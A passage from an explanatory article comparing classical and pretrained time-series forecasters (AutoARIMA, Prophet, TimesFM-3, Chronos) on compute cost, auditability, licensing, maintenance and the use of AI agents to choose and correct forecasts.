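| AutoARIMA | One core | 2,370 ms | 658 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | CPU, 12 threads | 47 ms | 13 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | Consumer graphics card | 25 ms | 7 hours |

AutoARIMA took 50 times as long as TimesFM-3 on an ordinary processor, partly because TimesFM-3 used twelve threads and AutoARIMA one core. Even if all twelve threads were busy the whole time, TimesFM-3 used about 565 ms of processor time per series, less than a quarter of AutoARIMA's. On the same basis, AutoETS used about a fifth as much processor time as TimesFM-3, and Theta about a sixtieth.

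AutoARIMA is slow because it fits dozens of candidate models to each series. A pretrained forecaster skips this step because its developers have already trained it. Its model file takes up about 1.3 GB of memory and loads in a few seconds, however many series there are.

This test did not include Prophet. Nixtla's small hourly comparison implies that Prophet takes roughly 0.1 seconds per fit with fixed settings, which would put it near AutoETS, but that comparison used different hardware. The same comparison implies 2.5 seconds per series for AutoARIMA, close to the figure in the table.

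Nixtla also reports forecasting a million series in under 30 minutes with Ray, a system that spreads work across many machines. That speed depends mostly on the method and the number of processors. At the rates in the table, doing the same job in half an hour would take about 1,300 cores with AutoARIMA and five with Theta.

These forecasts cost little to compute. If a core-hour costs five cents, one AutoARIMA run over a million series costs about $33. Repeating it every night would cost a firm about $12,000 a year, while nightly runs of Theta would cost less than $50 a year. The firm could save most of the $12,000 by choosing the ARIMA orders and coefficients once a month and only feeding in new observations in between. Taylor and Letham were probably right to treat computing as a minor problem, since a single analyst costs far more than any of these runs.

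### Inspection and audit

An analyst can break an ARIMA forecast into the terms that produced it. In the ARIMA section's example, the shop's January forecast of 126 was last January's 120 plus 0.6 times December's gain of 10. If a manager asks why the figure is so high, the analyst can point to December's gain. Prophet's separate curves are even easier to read, and a seasonal naive forecast takes one sentence to explain.

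Unlike simple methods, pretrained forecasters offer no clear way to trace an error to its cause. When TimesFM-3 predicted a long decline for series that had levelled off, Ebrahim and colleagues could describe the mistake but not explain it. They suggest that where regulation requires a firm to justify its forecasts, being able to explain errors may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

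However, an auditor may only need to reproduce a forecast, which a pretrained model can do. When Ebrahim and colleagues reran part of their experiment with the same version of TimesFM-3, they got exactly the same numbers. They warn that other hardware might change the last digits.

In practice, a firm with half a million ARIMA models inspects only the few hundred forecasts that its software flags or that a manager complains about. It could run a pretrained model on every series and fit a transparent model only to those few hundred, but the transparent model would explain its own forecast rather than the pretrained model's.

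### Licences and maintenance

Some firms are not allowed to use the most accurate model. Google's licence for the TimesFM-3 weights permits use "solely for your Non-Commercial Purposes" and requires a separate agreement for commercial or production work.

The restriction is a poor reason to go back to ARIMA, however, because the weights of Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and the older TimesFM-2.5 have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. These models were less dependable than TimesFM-3 in Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation, but two of them performed about as well on the M4 data.

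Prophet has the equally permissive MIT licence, but it has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released on 1 August 2026. Its developers plan no new features, but they accept bug fixes, compatibility updates, and changes that bring the R version level with the Python one. Version 1.5.0, released in October, mainly fixed the evaluation functions.

The R version of Prophet that Taylor and Letham published in March 2021 was still current in December 2025. By then CRAN, the main archive of R packages, had set a deadline of 8 February 2026 for fixing problems in it. Cuong Duong took over as maintainer and released a new version in January, about two weeks before the deadline.

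Maintenance mode doesn't make Prophet's existing forecasts any worse, since the model's equations have hardly changed since 2017. But Prophet's main weakness, its lack of terms for recent values, will now presumably never be fixed. In Meta's announcement of NeuralProphet, Triebe and colleagues describe Prophet as an industry standard whose lack of this "local context" had caused difficulties for users.

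Firms also keep Prophet because they have built systems around it. Amadeus, a travel technology company, maintains Helter Skelter, a simplified version of Prophet written for large clusters of machines. Replacing a system like that takes work and carries some risk, which a small gain in accuracy may not justify. This is a sensible reason to keep Prophet where it already works, but not to choose it for a new project.

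### Agents that choose the model

Simple models may also be used by AI agents in the future. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), shako, a pseudonymous forecaster who has built forecasts at the US Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, predicts that general AI agents will study each forecasting problem and fit something close to a structural model. A structural model has explicit terms for trend, seasonality and known causes, and Prophet is a basic example. Shako expects pretrained forecasters to have only limited uses.

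The best pretrained models on fev-bench had only 35 to 40% less error than the seasonal naive rule, and a single linear layer had beaten several Transformers. Because pretraining seems to help so little, shako infers that time series contain much less shared structure than language does. The essay adds that benchmarks consist mostly of tidy series that somebody thought worth publishing. In shako's experience, real forecasting systems always needed more than standard models run on each series.

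The last point is the most convincing because it matches what Taylor and Letham found at Facebook. The 35 to 40% figure is weaker evidence. If most of the remaining error is noise, no method can remove it, so an agent with a structural model would face the same limit. The agent could do better only by using information from outside the series, such as an email about next month's price rise. The linear layer's success is also dated evidence, because it was measured against early Transformers and later ones did much better.

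Current results mostly favour pretraining. Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026) say in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* that large-scale pretraining now defines the state of the art. Most of them work at Amazon, which develops Chronos, but the public leaderboards also support this claim.

The agents that do well on these benchmarks tend to rely on pretrained forecasters too. TimeCopilot, which Azul Garza and Renée Rosillo released in 2025, reached state-of-the-art accuracy on GIFT-Eval by combining several of them. MoiraiAgent, one of the systems tested in *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), connects the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to the pretrained forecaster Moirai-2. The agent reads the history from a file, gets a forecast from Moirai-2, and writes code to check the forecast and adjust it when other information justifies a change. Agents are taking over the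 work of choosing and correcting forecasts, as shako expected, but they often start from the pretrained models they were supposed to replace.

The language model's contribution is less clear. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, describes the evidence as mixed. In some systems, removing the language component left accuracy unchanged or improved it. According to the survey, language models are most promising when a forecast depends on written information or outside events, or needs an explanation that people can check.

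Agents are also expensive for this field. MoiraiAgent may produce up to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) per forecast. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it would cost up to 16 cents per series, or $80,000 for the supermarket's half a million series. AutoARIMA would cost about $16 for the same series. If the agent handled only the 1% of series flagged by an automatic check, it would cost at most $800. It would then take the analyst's role in Taylor and Letham's loop, and a cheap method would produce all the other forecasts.
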